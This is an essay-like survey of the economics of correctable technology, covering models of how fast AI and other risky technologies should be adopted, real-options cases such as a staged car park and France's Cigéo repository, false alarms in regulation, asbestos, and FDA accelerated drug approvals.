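Suppose that the technology of the company in the earlier examples now runs for two years. Each year it earns 100 if it is harmless or loses 200 if it is harmful, and the probability that it is harmful is 40 per cent. The table gives expected totals over the two years, ignoring discounting. In the first column, everyone knows after one year whether the technology is harmful. In the second, they know only if somebody has used it.

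| | Harm shows with time | Harm shows only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, able to stop | 40 | 40 |
| Go ahead, unable to stop | −40 | −40 |
| Hold back for a year | 60 | 0 |

Going ahead loses 20 on average in the first year. A company that is able to stop has a 60 per cent chance of earning 100 in the second year. If it holds back, it avoids the first year's loss, and it keeps the same chance of earning 100 if time alone reveals the harm. But if the harm shows only in use, the company learns nothing by waiting. It still faces a 40 per cent chance of harm, so it never goes ahead.

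The ability to stop is therefore worth nothing in the first column, where the company does best to wait either way. In the second column it is worth 40, because the company does best to run the experiment if it can stop and to forgo the technology if it can't. Collingridge's advice to proceed with something correctable is strongest when people can learn only by proceeding. He seems to have had that situation in mind, since he thought a technology's consequences become clear only after it has spread.

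The second column assumes that a year's use is enough to reveal any harm. Detecting a slow poison takes time as well as use, and a company that expands quickly in the meantime exposes more people before anyone sees the damage.

### How fast should a transformative technology spread?

Several economists have recently applied these ideas to technologies that could change the whole economy, mostly with artificial intelligence in mind. Their advice ranges from decades of caution to immediate adoption, largely because they make different assumptions about learning.

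Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns by waiting. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, when it arrives does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore evidence that none is coming, even if hardly anybody is using the technology.

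In one numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. If a disaster happens, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it and suffer damage of between one and five times their output. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors start first and reach full adoption after about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because waiting sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

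Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption about learning by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They concede that people may also learn from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Their remedies include keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They acknowledge that a regulator would need some knowledge of the damage to expect in each sector to do this. Their case for delay therefore also requires a prediction of harm.

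Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If nobody adopts it, nobody learns anything, and if everybody does, one period settles the matter. Let $b$ be the benefit per period, $d$ the damage if the technology is harmful, $p$ the probability that it is, and $a$ the factor that converts next period's money into today's. If adoption is reversible, society should adopt fully at once whenever

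$$p \le \frac{(1+a)\,b}{d+a\,b}$$

and otherwise not at all. (The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus.) The company's figures correspond to $b=100$ and $d=300$. Without learning, going ahead makes sense only up to a one-third chance of harm. With learning and no discounting, the limit is 50 per cent.

Gans also finds a reason for caution when people cannot undo adoption, but starting small can still be better than staying out, because it may reveal harm in time to prevent a much larger loss. Suppose that harm is 35 per cent likely. At full scale the company loses 10 on average over two years. At half scale it loses 2.5 on average in the first year and has an even chance of noticing any harm. If it notices harm, it is stuck at half scale and loses 100 in the second year. Otherwise it expands. The average gain in the second year is 12.5, so the company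 comes out 10 ahead on average over the two years.

The answer depends heavily on how informative a small trial is. Gans assumes that a quarter of full adoption gives a quarter of the chance of detection. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer who can release an AI system to a limited number of people, and they assume that the first users provide the most information. In one version of their formula, testing with a quarter of the users needed for certainty gives a 50 per cent chance of useful information. When early users are this informative and testing has no fixed cost, a regulator who would otherwise refuse a risky system always does better to allow a small test first.

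One proposal is a rule with two stages. The regulator first permits full release or requires a test of a set size, then uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. The argument for this rule over a tax on the harm is that developers who are too optimistic expect a small tax bill and release too much. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, but it does need its own estimate of the harm and, to set the size of the test, an estimate of how much each user will reveal.

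The other crucial assumption is that a developer can withdraw a released system. If it can't be withdrawn, Guerreiro and colleagues say the regulator should approve systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. They reach this rule by giving the second period no weight, so there is no later decision for a test to inform. Gans's model still gives the second period weight, which is why an irreversible trial can be worthwhile in it.

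Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about the risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing as an example. Under that project, announced in April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about possible risks before deploying it more widely.

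### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A firm chooses the scale $\ell_t$ of its technology in each period and can never reduce it. It learns more as the scale grows and as time passes, and some side effects may show up only after enough of both. A larger scale brings society more benefit if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad. The firm cares too little about the harm, or gains too much from success, so it is more willing than society to take the risk.

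The regulator sets a cap $\bar\ell_t$ for each period, and the firm may choose any scale that satisfies

$$\ell_{t-1}\le \ell_t\le \bar\ell_t$$

The regulator sets the speed limit by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The limit is "adaptive" because the regulator revises it as new information arrives. The firm pays nothing while it stays within the limit.

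Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including any tax, gives a better guarantee. A regulator may not know what the firm has learned privately or how far its interests differ from society's. For each possible rule, they take the firm that would produce the worst average result for society, and then look for the rule whose worst result is best:

$$\max_{\text{rules}}\;\min_{\text{firms}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\text{society's payoff}]$$

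If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than run the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that. The speed limit guarantees that result. A firm that expands as fast as the limit allows does what the regulator would have done. If it expands more slowly, it has found a reason to be careful, and a reason that persuades a firm so keen on risk is good enough for society too.

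In the half-scale example, harm is 35 per cent likely and the choice is between no deployment, half scale and full scale. The regulator would limit deployment to half scale in the first year and allow full scale in the second unless someone notices a harm. A firm that keeps all the profit but bears only a quarter of the damage would prefer to start at full scale, where it expects to earn 47.5 a year, but the limit prevents this. If the firm's private tests show that the technology is harmful, it does not deploy, because bearing even a quarter of the damage would make it lose money.

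The other main result is about whether the regulator will stick to the rule. A regulator may announce a strict policy and later have good reason to abandon it, because the firm's behaviour has revealed new information or because the technology has already spread. A firm that expects this can act now to influence the later policy. Of the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that the regulator never has such a reason to replace, provided the number of possible scales is finite. This property, which economists call time-consistency, means that the regulator does not have to bind its successors for the rule to work.

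The guarantee takes the worst case over firms, as maximin does over outcomes, but it averages over whether the technology is harmful. The regulator therefore needs a prior probability of harm, and also has to know how large the benefits and damage would be. In the example, a regulator who put the probability of harm below 25 per cent would allow full scale at once, while one who put it above 37.5 per cent would allow nothing, even though both followed the theorem. Koh and Sanguanmoo have shown that a regulator can do without knowledge of the firm's secrets and motives, but the need for prediction that Croy pointed out remains.

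The result also covers only firms that know at least as much as the regulator and are more willing to take risks than society is. It does not apply to a company that holds back a useful technology for fear of lawsuits, and a cap would not speed such a company up. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow expansion can also give people time to make a technology safer. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

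In the 2 June 2026 version of their paper, they comment on the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. With hindsight they think the call "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

Hindsight is a poor test of the letter's proposal for a six-month pause, because a precaution can be worth taking even if it turns out to be unnecessary. A better objection is that people learn little during a pause about harms that appear only in use. The signatories had a partial answer, since they wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and some of that work can be done without deploying anything new.

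## What has correctability cost in real projects, and what has it returned?

Factory owners were paying for flexibility long before Collingridge recommended it. In *Production and Distribution in the Short Run* (1939), the economist George Stigler pointed out that a plant built to handle varying output has a higher minimum cost than one built for a single rate of output, but loses less when output changes.

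Suppose a rigid plant makes 100 units a day at $10 each, or 80 or 120 units at $12 each. A flexible plant makes 100 units at $10.50 each, or 80 or 120 at $11 each. On a 100-unit day, the flexible plant costs $50 more to run. On other days it costs $100 less on average, if high and low output are equally common. The owner should therefore build the flexible plant if output differs from 100 units on more than one day in three.

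The owner can count such days in old order books, so this kind of flexibility is easy to value. But it protects only against changes in quantity. It doesn't help if customers start wanting a different product, or if the chimney turns out to be poisoning the neighbours.

### A car park that can grow

The owners of a shopping centre face a similar choice when they build a car park, because they don't know how many drivers will want to use it in ten or twenty years. *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) estimates what flexibility would be worth to them by modelling a multi-storey garage with figures extrapolated from the Bluewater centre in England. Bluewater's car parks have columns strong enough to carry extra floors.

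Each floor of the model garage holds 200 cars. Forecast demand is 750 spaces on opening day and about 1,700 after twenty years. A space in use earns $10,000 a year, and every space, used or not, costs $2,000 a year to run. If the forecast were certain, the best garage would have six floors and a net present value of $6.24 million.

The researchers then simulated 2,000 futures in which demand could be up to 50 per cent above or below the forecast and grew unevenly from year to year. The expected value of the six-floor garage fell to $2.87 million, because a full garage earns nothing from extra drivers, while a half-empty one still incurs costs. The alternative was to start with four floors on stronger columns and add a floor whenever demand had exceeded capacity for two years running.

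| $ million | Six floors, fixed | Four floors, strong columns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment | 22.74 | 14.48 |
| Expected net present value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Worst outcome | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| Best outcome | 13.78 | 14.80 |

Correctability cost about $0.7 million, because the stronger columns add 5 per cent to the initial construction cost. De Neufville and colleagues put the value of flexibility at $2.25 million by comparing the two designs in the table. But the best fixed design was a five-floor garage with an expected value of $2.94 million. Compared with that garage, flexibility was worth $2.18 million after subtracting the cost of the columns, or about three times what they cost. The five-floor garage would have done as well only if the columns had added 21 per cent to the construction cost instead of 5.

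Part of the improvement in the worst outcome came from the garage's small size, not from the columns. A fixed four-floor garage would also have avoided the largest losses, but it could never have made much money. The columns let the owners build small without giving up the profits from a busy garage.

The range of demand was an assumption, but a developer could check it against traffic at similar shopping centres. The gain comes from a simulation, not the accounts of a working garage. The columns help only if the owners build too little at first. If shoppers stopped driving, the owners would have spent the $0.7 million for nothing.

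The Portuguese government spent considerably more on steel, construction and access for Lisbon's bridge across the Tagus so that it could one day carry trains on a second deck. The bridge opened in 1966, and the provision worked when trains were added in 1999. After 33 years, every dollar spent on the provision had to save five dollars to break even at an interest rate of 5 per cent, or 42 dollars at the 12 per cent used for the garage.

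### Satellites launched in stages

The satellite phone company Iridium spent about $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites, opened for business in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Its rival Globalstar, which had 48 satellites, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Both companies had sized their networks using customer forecasts made years earlier. By the time the satellites were in orbit, mobile networks on the ground had taken much of that market.

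In 2004, Olivier de Weck, Richard de Neufville and Mathieu Chaize asked what such a company could gain by launching a small network first and adding satellites only if customers came. They found that improvements of about 30 per cent were possible, as de Neufville and colleagues report. The result is counterfactual, since neither company launched its network that way. It is also an average over simulated futures, not an estimate of what Iridium would have saved. With as few customers as actually came, a small first stage would presumably have saved a larger share.

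Building a satellite network in stages is harder than adding floors to a garage. A company can't open a telephone service with ten satellites in low orbit, because callers would have no satellite overhead for much of the day. In *Enhancing the economics of satellite constellations via staged deployment and orbital reconfiguration*, Chaize combined staged launches with moving the satellites already in orbit, so that old and new ones form an efficient pattern together. The company has to build in and pay for this ability to move before it knows how many customers it will have.

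Paying for correctability is not always worthwhile. In *Deployment Strategies for Reconfigurable Satellite Constellations*, Straub, Hastings and colleagues found that satellites that can change their orbits to photograph the Earth better are not cost-effective when demand is extremely low. Likewise, the ability to stop was worth nothing to the company with the warning system when harm was very unlikely.

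A small first stage may also reduce the demand it is meant to test. Science Trends' *A New Cost-Effective Deployment Strategy For Satellite Constellations* points out that staging a whole global network works well if customers are spread evenly over the Earth and will tolerate poor service at first. But the profitable customers are concentrated in places such as Europe and the United States, and they can turn to competitors. A company that started with poor service might have concluded that nobody wanted satellite telephones, when people only disliked the service it offered.

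Planners in the early 1990s had no record of satellite telephone companies from which to estimate the chance of failure, but they could have made a rough estimate from how far other telephone companies had missed their forecasts. Like the utility with its small power stations, they would not have needed to predict why customers might stay away. But Iridium and Globalstar are well-known examples because they failed. If the customers had come, a staged network would probably have needed more launches and turned some customers away.

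### Waste that later generations can dig up

France plans to bury 83,000 cubic metres of its most dangerous radioactive waste in a layer of clay 500 metres below ground, near the village of Bure. The national waste agency, Andra, is in charge of the project, called Cigéo. A 2016 law requires the repository to be reversible. ASNR's *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), an opinion by the French nuclear safety authority, quotes the legal definition, which says later generations must be able either to continue building and operating the repository or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The law requires gradual construction, an adaptable design, flexible operation and the ability to retrieve waste packages. This duty is closer to corrigibility than to reversibility in the narrow sense.

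The law requires reversibility for at least a hundred years. Opponents complained to the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), France's constitutional court, that it did not guarantee reversibility beyond that, but the court upheld the law. In practice, packages could be retrieved during the operating period but not after the repository closes.

Amblard and Salmon (2026), one from each house of parliament, explain in *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* how the need for retrieval affects the design. The packages must be standardised, tough enough to be handled again, and stored with enough space around them for a machine to grip them. The storage tunnels must withstand the slow squeeze of the surrounding clay for over a century. The rails and robots must still work too, and robots may have to clean rust off the packages before pulling them out. Much of this remains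 unproven. ASNR wants more evidence about the corrosion of metal parts and the risk of explosions before it accepts that retrieval would be safe, and Andra will test the equipment during a pilot phase.

The extra cost of reversibility is hard to find. According to Amblard and Salmon, the government set the project's total cost at €37 billion in 2026, up from €25 billion in 2016. Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026) gives the official figure as €33.36 billion. The €37 billion covers studies, construction and operation together, so it does not show how much reversibility adds.

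The project's length also makes its cost hard to estimate. At a hearing in 2014, witnesses told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that nobody could settle the cost of the waste until lawmakers had defined reversibility. When deputies returned to the subject in 2016, estimates of the whole project ranged from €20 billion to €34.5 billion. ASNR (2025), in a separate opinion on the cost, noted that the difficulty of projecting present assumptions over about 150 years limits any estimate.

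Keeping the waste retrievable and actually retrieving it are also separate expenses. ANCCLI's *La réversibilité et la récupérabilité* (2017), a white paper by the association of France's local nuclear information committees, discusses who should pay for each. The cost of retrieval could be enormous. Pierre-Marie Abadie, then Andra's director, acknowledged that removing the waste after 70 years of deliveries would take about another 70 years. Such a long response time would make the repository not very corrigible, even though it would be reversible.

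Reversibility also adds safety risks. Keeping a repository open requires ventilation, maintenance and guards, none of which it needs once it is closed and relies on the clay. The witnesses and experts whom Amblard and Salmon consulted generally thought the operating period more dangerous than the distant future. Taking packages out would expose workers to radiation and could cause a fire or a dropped package, so Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the commission that evaluates French research on nuclear waste, insisted that any decision to retrieve them must be justified. ASNR has also asked for a study of what would happen if people abandoned the repository while it was still open, a danger that closing it would remove.

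This is a strong argument for sealing a repository once it is full, but a weaker one against designing it for retrieval. Cigéo would take about a century to fill. The first high-level waste would not go underground until 2080, and closure is planned for about 2150. The site has to stay open for most of that time anyway, so designing for retrieval mainly adds the cost of sturdier tunnels, packages and equipment. Safety and retrievability conflict most when one section is full and the rest of the site is still in use, because sealing that section makes it safer but its contents harder to reach.

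A new energy policy could give people a reason to change course, and that has already happened. ASNR found that running existing reactors for 60 years instead of 50, and building six new ones, would not undermine the studies showing that the design could adapt. The provision for adaptability has therefore proved useful on paper, before excavation has begun. Someone might also invent a better treatment for the waste, but there is no sensible way to estimate the probability that one will exist in 2120.

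A third is that the repository will leak. The record on this is thin, but it includes the Asse salt mine in Germany, where operators buried about 126,000 containers of low- and medium-level waste between 1967 and 1978 with no plan to take them out. Salt water has been seeping in since 1988, and in 2013 the German parliament passed a law requiring the operator to retrieve the waste, but retrieval has not begun. Asse was an old mine, whereas Andra has studied the clay at Bure for more than twenty years, so we cannot infer from Asse how likely a failure is in France. Asse does suggest that a country could plausibly want to retrieve buried waste, and that retrieval is very slow when nobody has prepared for it.

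At 5 per cent interest, a euro spent on preparation now would have to save €131 a century later, so ordinary investment arithmetic would hardly justify it. France adopted reversibility on other grounds. Amblard and Salmon describe it as a way to give the next generations some say in what happens to the waste.

Whether they will have that say depends on more than the engineering. Andra must review the state of reversibility at least every five years. Participants in workshops organised by ANCCLI (2026) wanted these reviews to inform parliament's decisions and involve the public. But the next milestone in the law after the authorisation is the start of the pilot phase, around 2050. Amblard and Salmon suggest an additional parliamentary evaluation in about 2040, partly to check how reversibility would work in practice.

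The inquiry commission shared this concern. *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that the commission approved the project after a public inquiry that closed on 16 July 2026, with two reservations, about parliamentary oversight and reversibility. The government has not yet authorised construction. If it does, earthworks would begin in 2028 and the first waste would arrive in about 2050, so the ability to retrieve waste cannot have produced any return yet.

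### Large units and small ones

Collingridge spent much of his later career studying projects that he thought had failed because they were inflexible. His examples in *The Management of Scale* (1992) have the features he treated as signs of inflexibility, such as long lead times and large units.

Britain ordered the Dungeness B nuclear power station in 1965, and it first produced electricity in 1983. From 1956, British governments paid councils larger subsidies for taller blocks of flats, and contractors built many of them from factory-made panels. In May 1968 a gas explosion brought down one corner of Ronan Point, a London tower that had opened two months earlier, and killed four people. Some councils later demolished such blocks while still repaying the loans. NASA justified the space shuttle with forecasts of dozens of flights a year, but the shuttles flew only 135 times in thirty years.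 When the *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA grounded the fleet for over two and a half years, and the United States had few other rockets ready because it had planned to rely on the shuttle. With large irrigation schemes, too, a government learns about mistakes after spending most of the money, because it has to build the dam and main canals before farmers can show whether the water suits them.

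Collingridge may have picked these projects because they went wrong, but later researchers have examined larger samples. In 2014, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues collected data on 401 electricity projects in 57 countries. The average cost overrun was 117 per cent for nuclear reactors, and about 70 per cent for hydroelectric dams, 8 per cent for wind farms and 1 per cent for solar plants. Croy's argument requires this sort of track record, which lets a planner expect a reactor to go well over budget even if the design is unfamiliar.

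Charlie Wilson and colleagues compared energy technologies of different unit sizes in a 2020 paper in *Science*. Technologies that come in small units, such as solar panels, tended to spread faster, and their prices tended to fall faster as people gained experience with them. They also involved less risk for investors. Because small units often wear out sooner, people have more chances to replace them with something better. These findings are correlations, and a solar panel differs from a nuclear reactor in many ways besides size. There may be no small alternative for some purposes, such as making steel in bulk.

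If small units also end up cheaper, nobody has to pay extra for their flexibility. But nobody could have relied on this in 1980, when Collingridge was writing. Solar panels then cost far too much to supply a national grid, and a country that wanted small power stations would have had to give up economies of scale. The price of solar panels fell because manufacturers made enormous numbers of them, which few people had predicted. The return on small units was therefore uncertain, and in this case it was much better than expected.

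Some large technologies have also worked. France began ordering big reactors in long series in 1974, and they have supplied most of its electricity for decades. But in 2022, about a dozen of them were shut because of corrosion in their pipes. Building many units to similar designs saves money but can repeat a mistake in all of them, even when the units are small. If a manufacturer sells a million identical heat pumps with a dangerous flaw, all of them have to be replaced, even though each one is cheap to replace.

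The car is the most awkward case for Collingridge. It was his leading example of a technology that people could no longer control, yet it shows only one of his four signs of inflexibility, its dependence on roads and fuel. A car is a small unit with a short lead time, and it costs very little compared with a power station. Small units protect buyers from large losses, since anyone who regrets buying a car can sell it, but not society from the combined effect of millions of purchases. They may even speed up entrenchment, because small technologies spread quickly.

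### Do the gains depend on prediction?

| Case | Price paid in advance | What was uncertain | Could anyone estimate the probabilities? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garage | About $0.7 million | Demand for parking | Roughly, from similar shopping centres | $2.2 million on average, in a simulation |
| Satellites | The ability to move satellites, and poorer service at first | Number of customers | Only by analogy with other telephone services | About 30 per cent, in a simulation |
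| Cigéo | Not known separately; some added risk while the site is open | Energy policy, leaks, better treatments | Hardly, apart from energy policy | None yet from retrieval |
| Small power units | Lost economies of scale, sometimes nothing | Demand and construction costs | Yes, from records of past projects | Smaller overruns, and often faster falls in price |

As Croy would have expected, the gain is clearest for the garage, where the uncertain quantity was best understood. The satellite companies knew less about their future customers, so the case for staging is less certain. Nobody can say how likely people are to want to dig up French nuclear waste, or what the ability to do so is worth.

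Part of this pattern comes from how analysts measure returns. The garage's $2.2 million is an average over simulated futures, and the simulation required someone to specify a range of demand and its probabilities. Where no one can specify these, no one can calculate the return on flexibility, even if it eventually proves very valuable. The missing figure for Cigéo is therefore weak evidence that reversibility isn't worth the money.

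The record of small units is better evidence against a strict reading of Croy. A planner who prefers wind farms to large dams needs to predict only that large projects often run into trouble, not whether the trouble will come from the geology, the contractor or a fall in demand. The garage's owners also didn't need a very accurate estimate of demand, because they could have paid four times as much for the columns and still come out slightly ahead on average.

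In all the cases with a measurable return, though, the mistake was commercial. Someone built too much or overpaid for it, and the people who stood to lose the money had every reason to look for the loss and could see it in their own accounts. Collingridge worried mainly about harms that fall on other people and that nobody is looking for. Cigéo is the only one of these projects in which somebody is paying to protect strangers from such a harm.

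## How reliable are warnings of harm, and are mistakes corrected in time?

When a technology harms other people, somebody has to notice the harm, find its cause and get it stopped, often against the wishes of those who profit from the technology. The earlier cost-benefit example assumed a detection rate of 80 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a company that always acted on the warning. Nobody has measured these rates for technologies in general, but the histories of particular warnings give some idea of what goes wrong.

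### How many alarms are false?

Critics of precaution, including Wildavsky, have published long lists of health and environmental scares that they consider groundless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched this literature and interviewed experts to identify alleged cases of needless regulation. They found 88 and concluded that only four were false alarms.

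A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner's fuller account for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, set the minimum for high confidence at 67 per cent. It relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on those by national agencies, and on journal articles where neither had reviewed the subject.

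| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, through a mechanism that appears not to matter in people. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted because it expected blight to be as destructive as it had been the year before, but the blight was less severe. Regulators were also slow to allow food irradiation, which proved safe for consumers.

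The most harmful of the four false alarms was about swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford, who preferred to "gamble on the side of caution", asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the injection. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others, and officials suspended the programme.

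One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have kept the option of vaccinating open at little risk to anybody's health. Other officials thought that distribution would take too long after those signs appeared for a stockpile to help much. They had some reason to think so, because in 1957 a flu epidemic had arrived early, when doctors had used only about a quarter of the available vaccine.

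Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and colleagues called many risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. This could explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also left out alarms that changed people's behaviour without any regulation. These can do damage too, as when fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after the MMR scare.

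A cost-benefit test needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless technologies that set off an alarm. The 88 cases could not provide it even if they were classified perfectly, because they include only alarms that somebody disputed. They leave out alarms that everyone accepted, needless rules that nobody wrote about, and all the harmless technologies that never worried anyone. In the earlier example with a thousand companies, 5 per cent of harmless technologies set off an alarm, but 36 per cent of the alarms (45 of 125) were false. Nobody could work out one percentage from the other without knowing how common harm was.

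The list does not even show what share of the disputed alarms were false. Assuming that regulators acted in all 28 cases of real risk and all 32 unsettled ones, the share is 6 per cent (4 of 64) if every unsettled risk turns out to be real, and 56 per cent (36 of 64) if none does.

Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. They compare their four cases with *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series of European Environment Agency case studies that are mostly about authorities that ignored early warnings. Counting examples in two collections chosen so differently cannot show which mistake is more common. Hansen and Tickner also argue that regulators can quickly catch a false alarm. That was true of swine flu, but less so of food irradiation. The United States withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and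 did not allow spices to be irradiated until 1983.

### A century of warnings about asbestos

*Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's case study in *Late lessons*, describes how long a correction can take after someone notices the harm. The table lists events in Britain, except where it names another country.

| Year | Warning | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reports that asbestos dust injures workers' lungs | None |
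| 1906 | A doctor describes a patient whose nine workmates had all died; a French inspector reports about 50 deaths | A government inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease |
| 1930 | A study finds lung scarring in 66 per cent of people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more | Dust rules for manufacturers in 1931, with only two prosecutions by 1968 |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the normal risk of lung cancer in long-serving workers | No new dust rules until 1969 |
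| 1960 | Doctors in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal within a year | New rules in 1969 that still ignore cancer |
| 1986 | A World Health Organization agency finds that all types of asbestos cause cancer, with no known safe level | Tighter limits in 1987 and 1989, and a ban adopted in 1998 |

The ban came a hundred years after Deane's report, though it would be unfair to blame officials for the whole delay. Deane listed asbestos as one of four dusty trades that were injuring people, and an official in 1898 could not have known that it would prove so much worse than most. But measures short of a ban were possible. The French inspector's report in 1906 already described equipment for capturing the dust at its source. After the 1930 study, officials could not use ignorance as an excuse for failing to enforce dust limits.

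The diseases also develop slowly, appearing 10 to 40 years after exposure, which made it hard to prove that existing conditions were dangerous. Whenever researchers showed that past conditions had been deadly, employers could reply that the air was now much cleaner, and nobody could test that claim for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". The doctor who gave evidence in 1906 made the same argument, and others were still making it long afterwards.

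People also looked for harm in the wrong places. Workers at British asbestos plants took the healthy pensioners at the annual party as a sign that the work was safe, overlooking those who had died. Researchers studied factories for decades before they paid much attention to the people who installed insulation, who were at greater risk. In the 1960s, the American doctor Irving Selikoff examined 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure and found asbestosis, the lung scarring caused by the dust, in 339. He used the trade union's records because the company had refused him access to its own.

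By one Dutch estimate, banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030, and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The estimate was made for Greenpeace, which had campaigned on the issue, but most of the deaths it counts were still avoidable in 1965 because those victims had not yet inhaled the dust.

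Asbestos is also a good argument for correcting known harms before the evidence is complete. Factory inspectors in the 1930s were worried about lung scarring, not mesothelioma. If they had enforced strict dust limits, they would have prevented many cancers that nobody had yet connected with asbestos. Correcting a known harm can also protect people from an unforeseen one that reaches them by the same route.

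### Drugs that have to prove themselves later

British asbestos manufacturers had no duty to find out whether their products were killing people, but some drug companies in the United States must keep testing their drugs after they start selling them. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on early signs, such as shrinking tumours, that are reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trials fail. This is close to what Collingridge wanted, since patients get the drug early and regulators can still correct a mistake.

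Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 approved uses of cancer drugs from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 (57 per cent) to regular approval, 16 (18 per cent) had been taken off the market, and 23 were still undecided. About one in four of the 67 settled approvals had therefore failed. A planner could use that rate to estimate the chance that the next approval will be a mistake, although the true rate may be higher if weak drugs take longer to settle.

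*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that had won regular approval by August 2024. Confirmation came sooner for drugs that proved highly beneficial, and later for those whose first trials had suggested little benefit or raised safety concerns. Companies have a reason to finish a trial quickly when they expect good results, so patients and doctors can treat a late trial as a mild warning.

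Only 25 of the 51 converted uses had evidence that patients lived longer. For the other 26, the FDA again relied on indirect measures. A drug that delays the growth of a tumour may make a patient's life better without making it longer, but indirect measures are weaker evidence that the original approval was right.

Naci and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received the drugs early and gained about 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. Around 30,000 patients took drugs for uses that later lost approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, while American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value. If early access had never lasted longer than 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the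 cost of each year gained would have fallen to about $179,000.

Withdrawals of accelerated approvals for cancer drugs have been slow. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) counts 230 accelerated approvals for cancer up to August 2025, of which 31 had ended in withdrawal. Of the 161 based on trials without a comparison group, the FDA had converted 71 to regular approval, after 3.8 years on average. Another 23 had been withdrawn, after 5.0 years on average and ten years in the slowest case. The remaining 67 were still awaiting a decision, and 18 of them had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials.

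Some of the withdrawals may themselves have been mistakes. Sixteen of the 23 followed a trial that failed to show a benefit. Of the other seven, two happened because the company could not recruit enough patients, three because the company did not supply the required data, and two because of safety problems. In the original trials of these seven drugs, tumours had responded in about 45 per cent of patients, compared with 23 per cent for the drugs that failed their later trials. A drug withdrawn because its company did not finish a trial may still help people, although a high response rate does not prove that it does.

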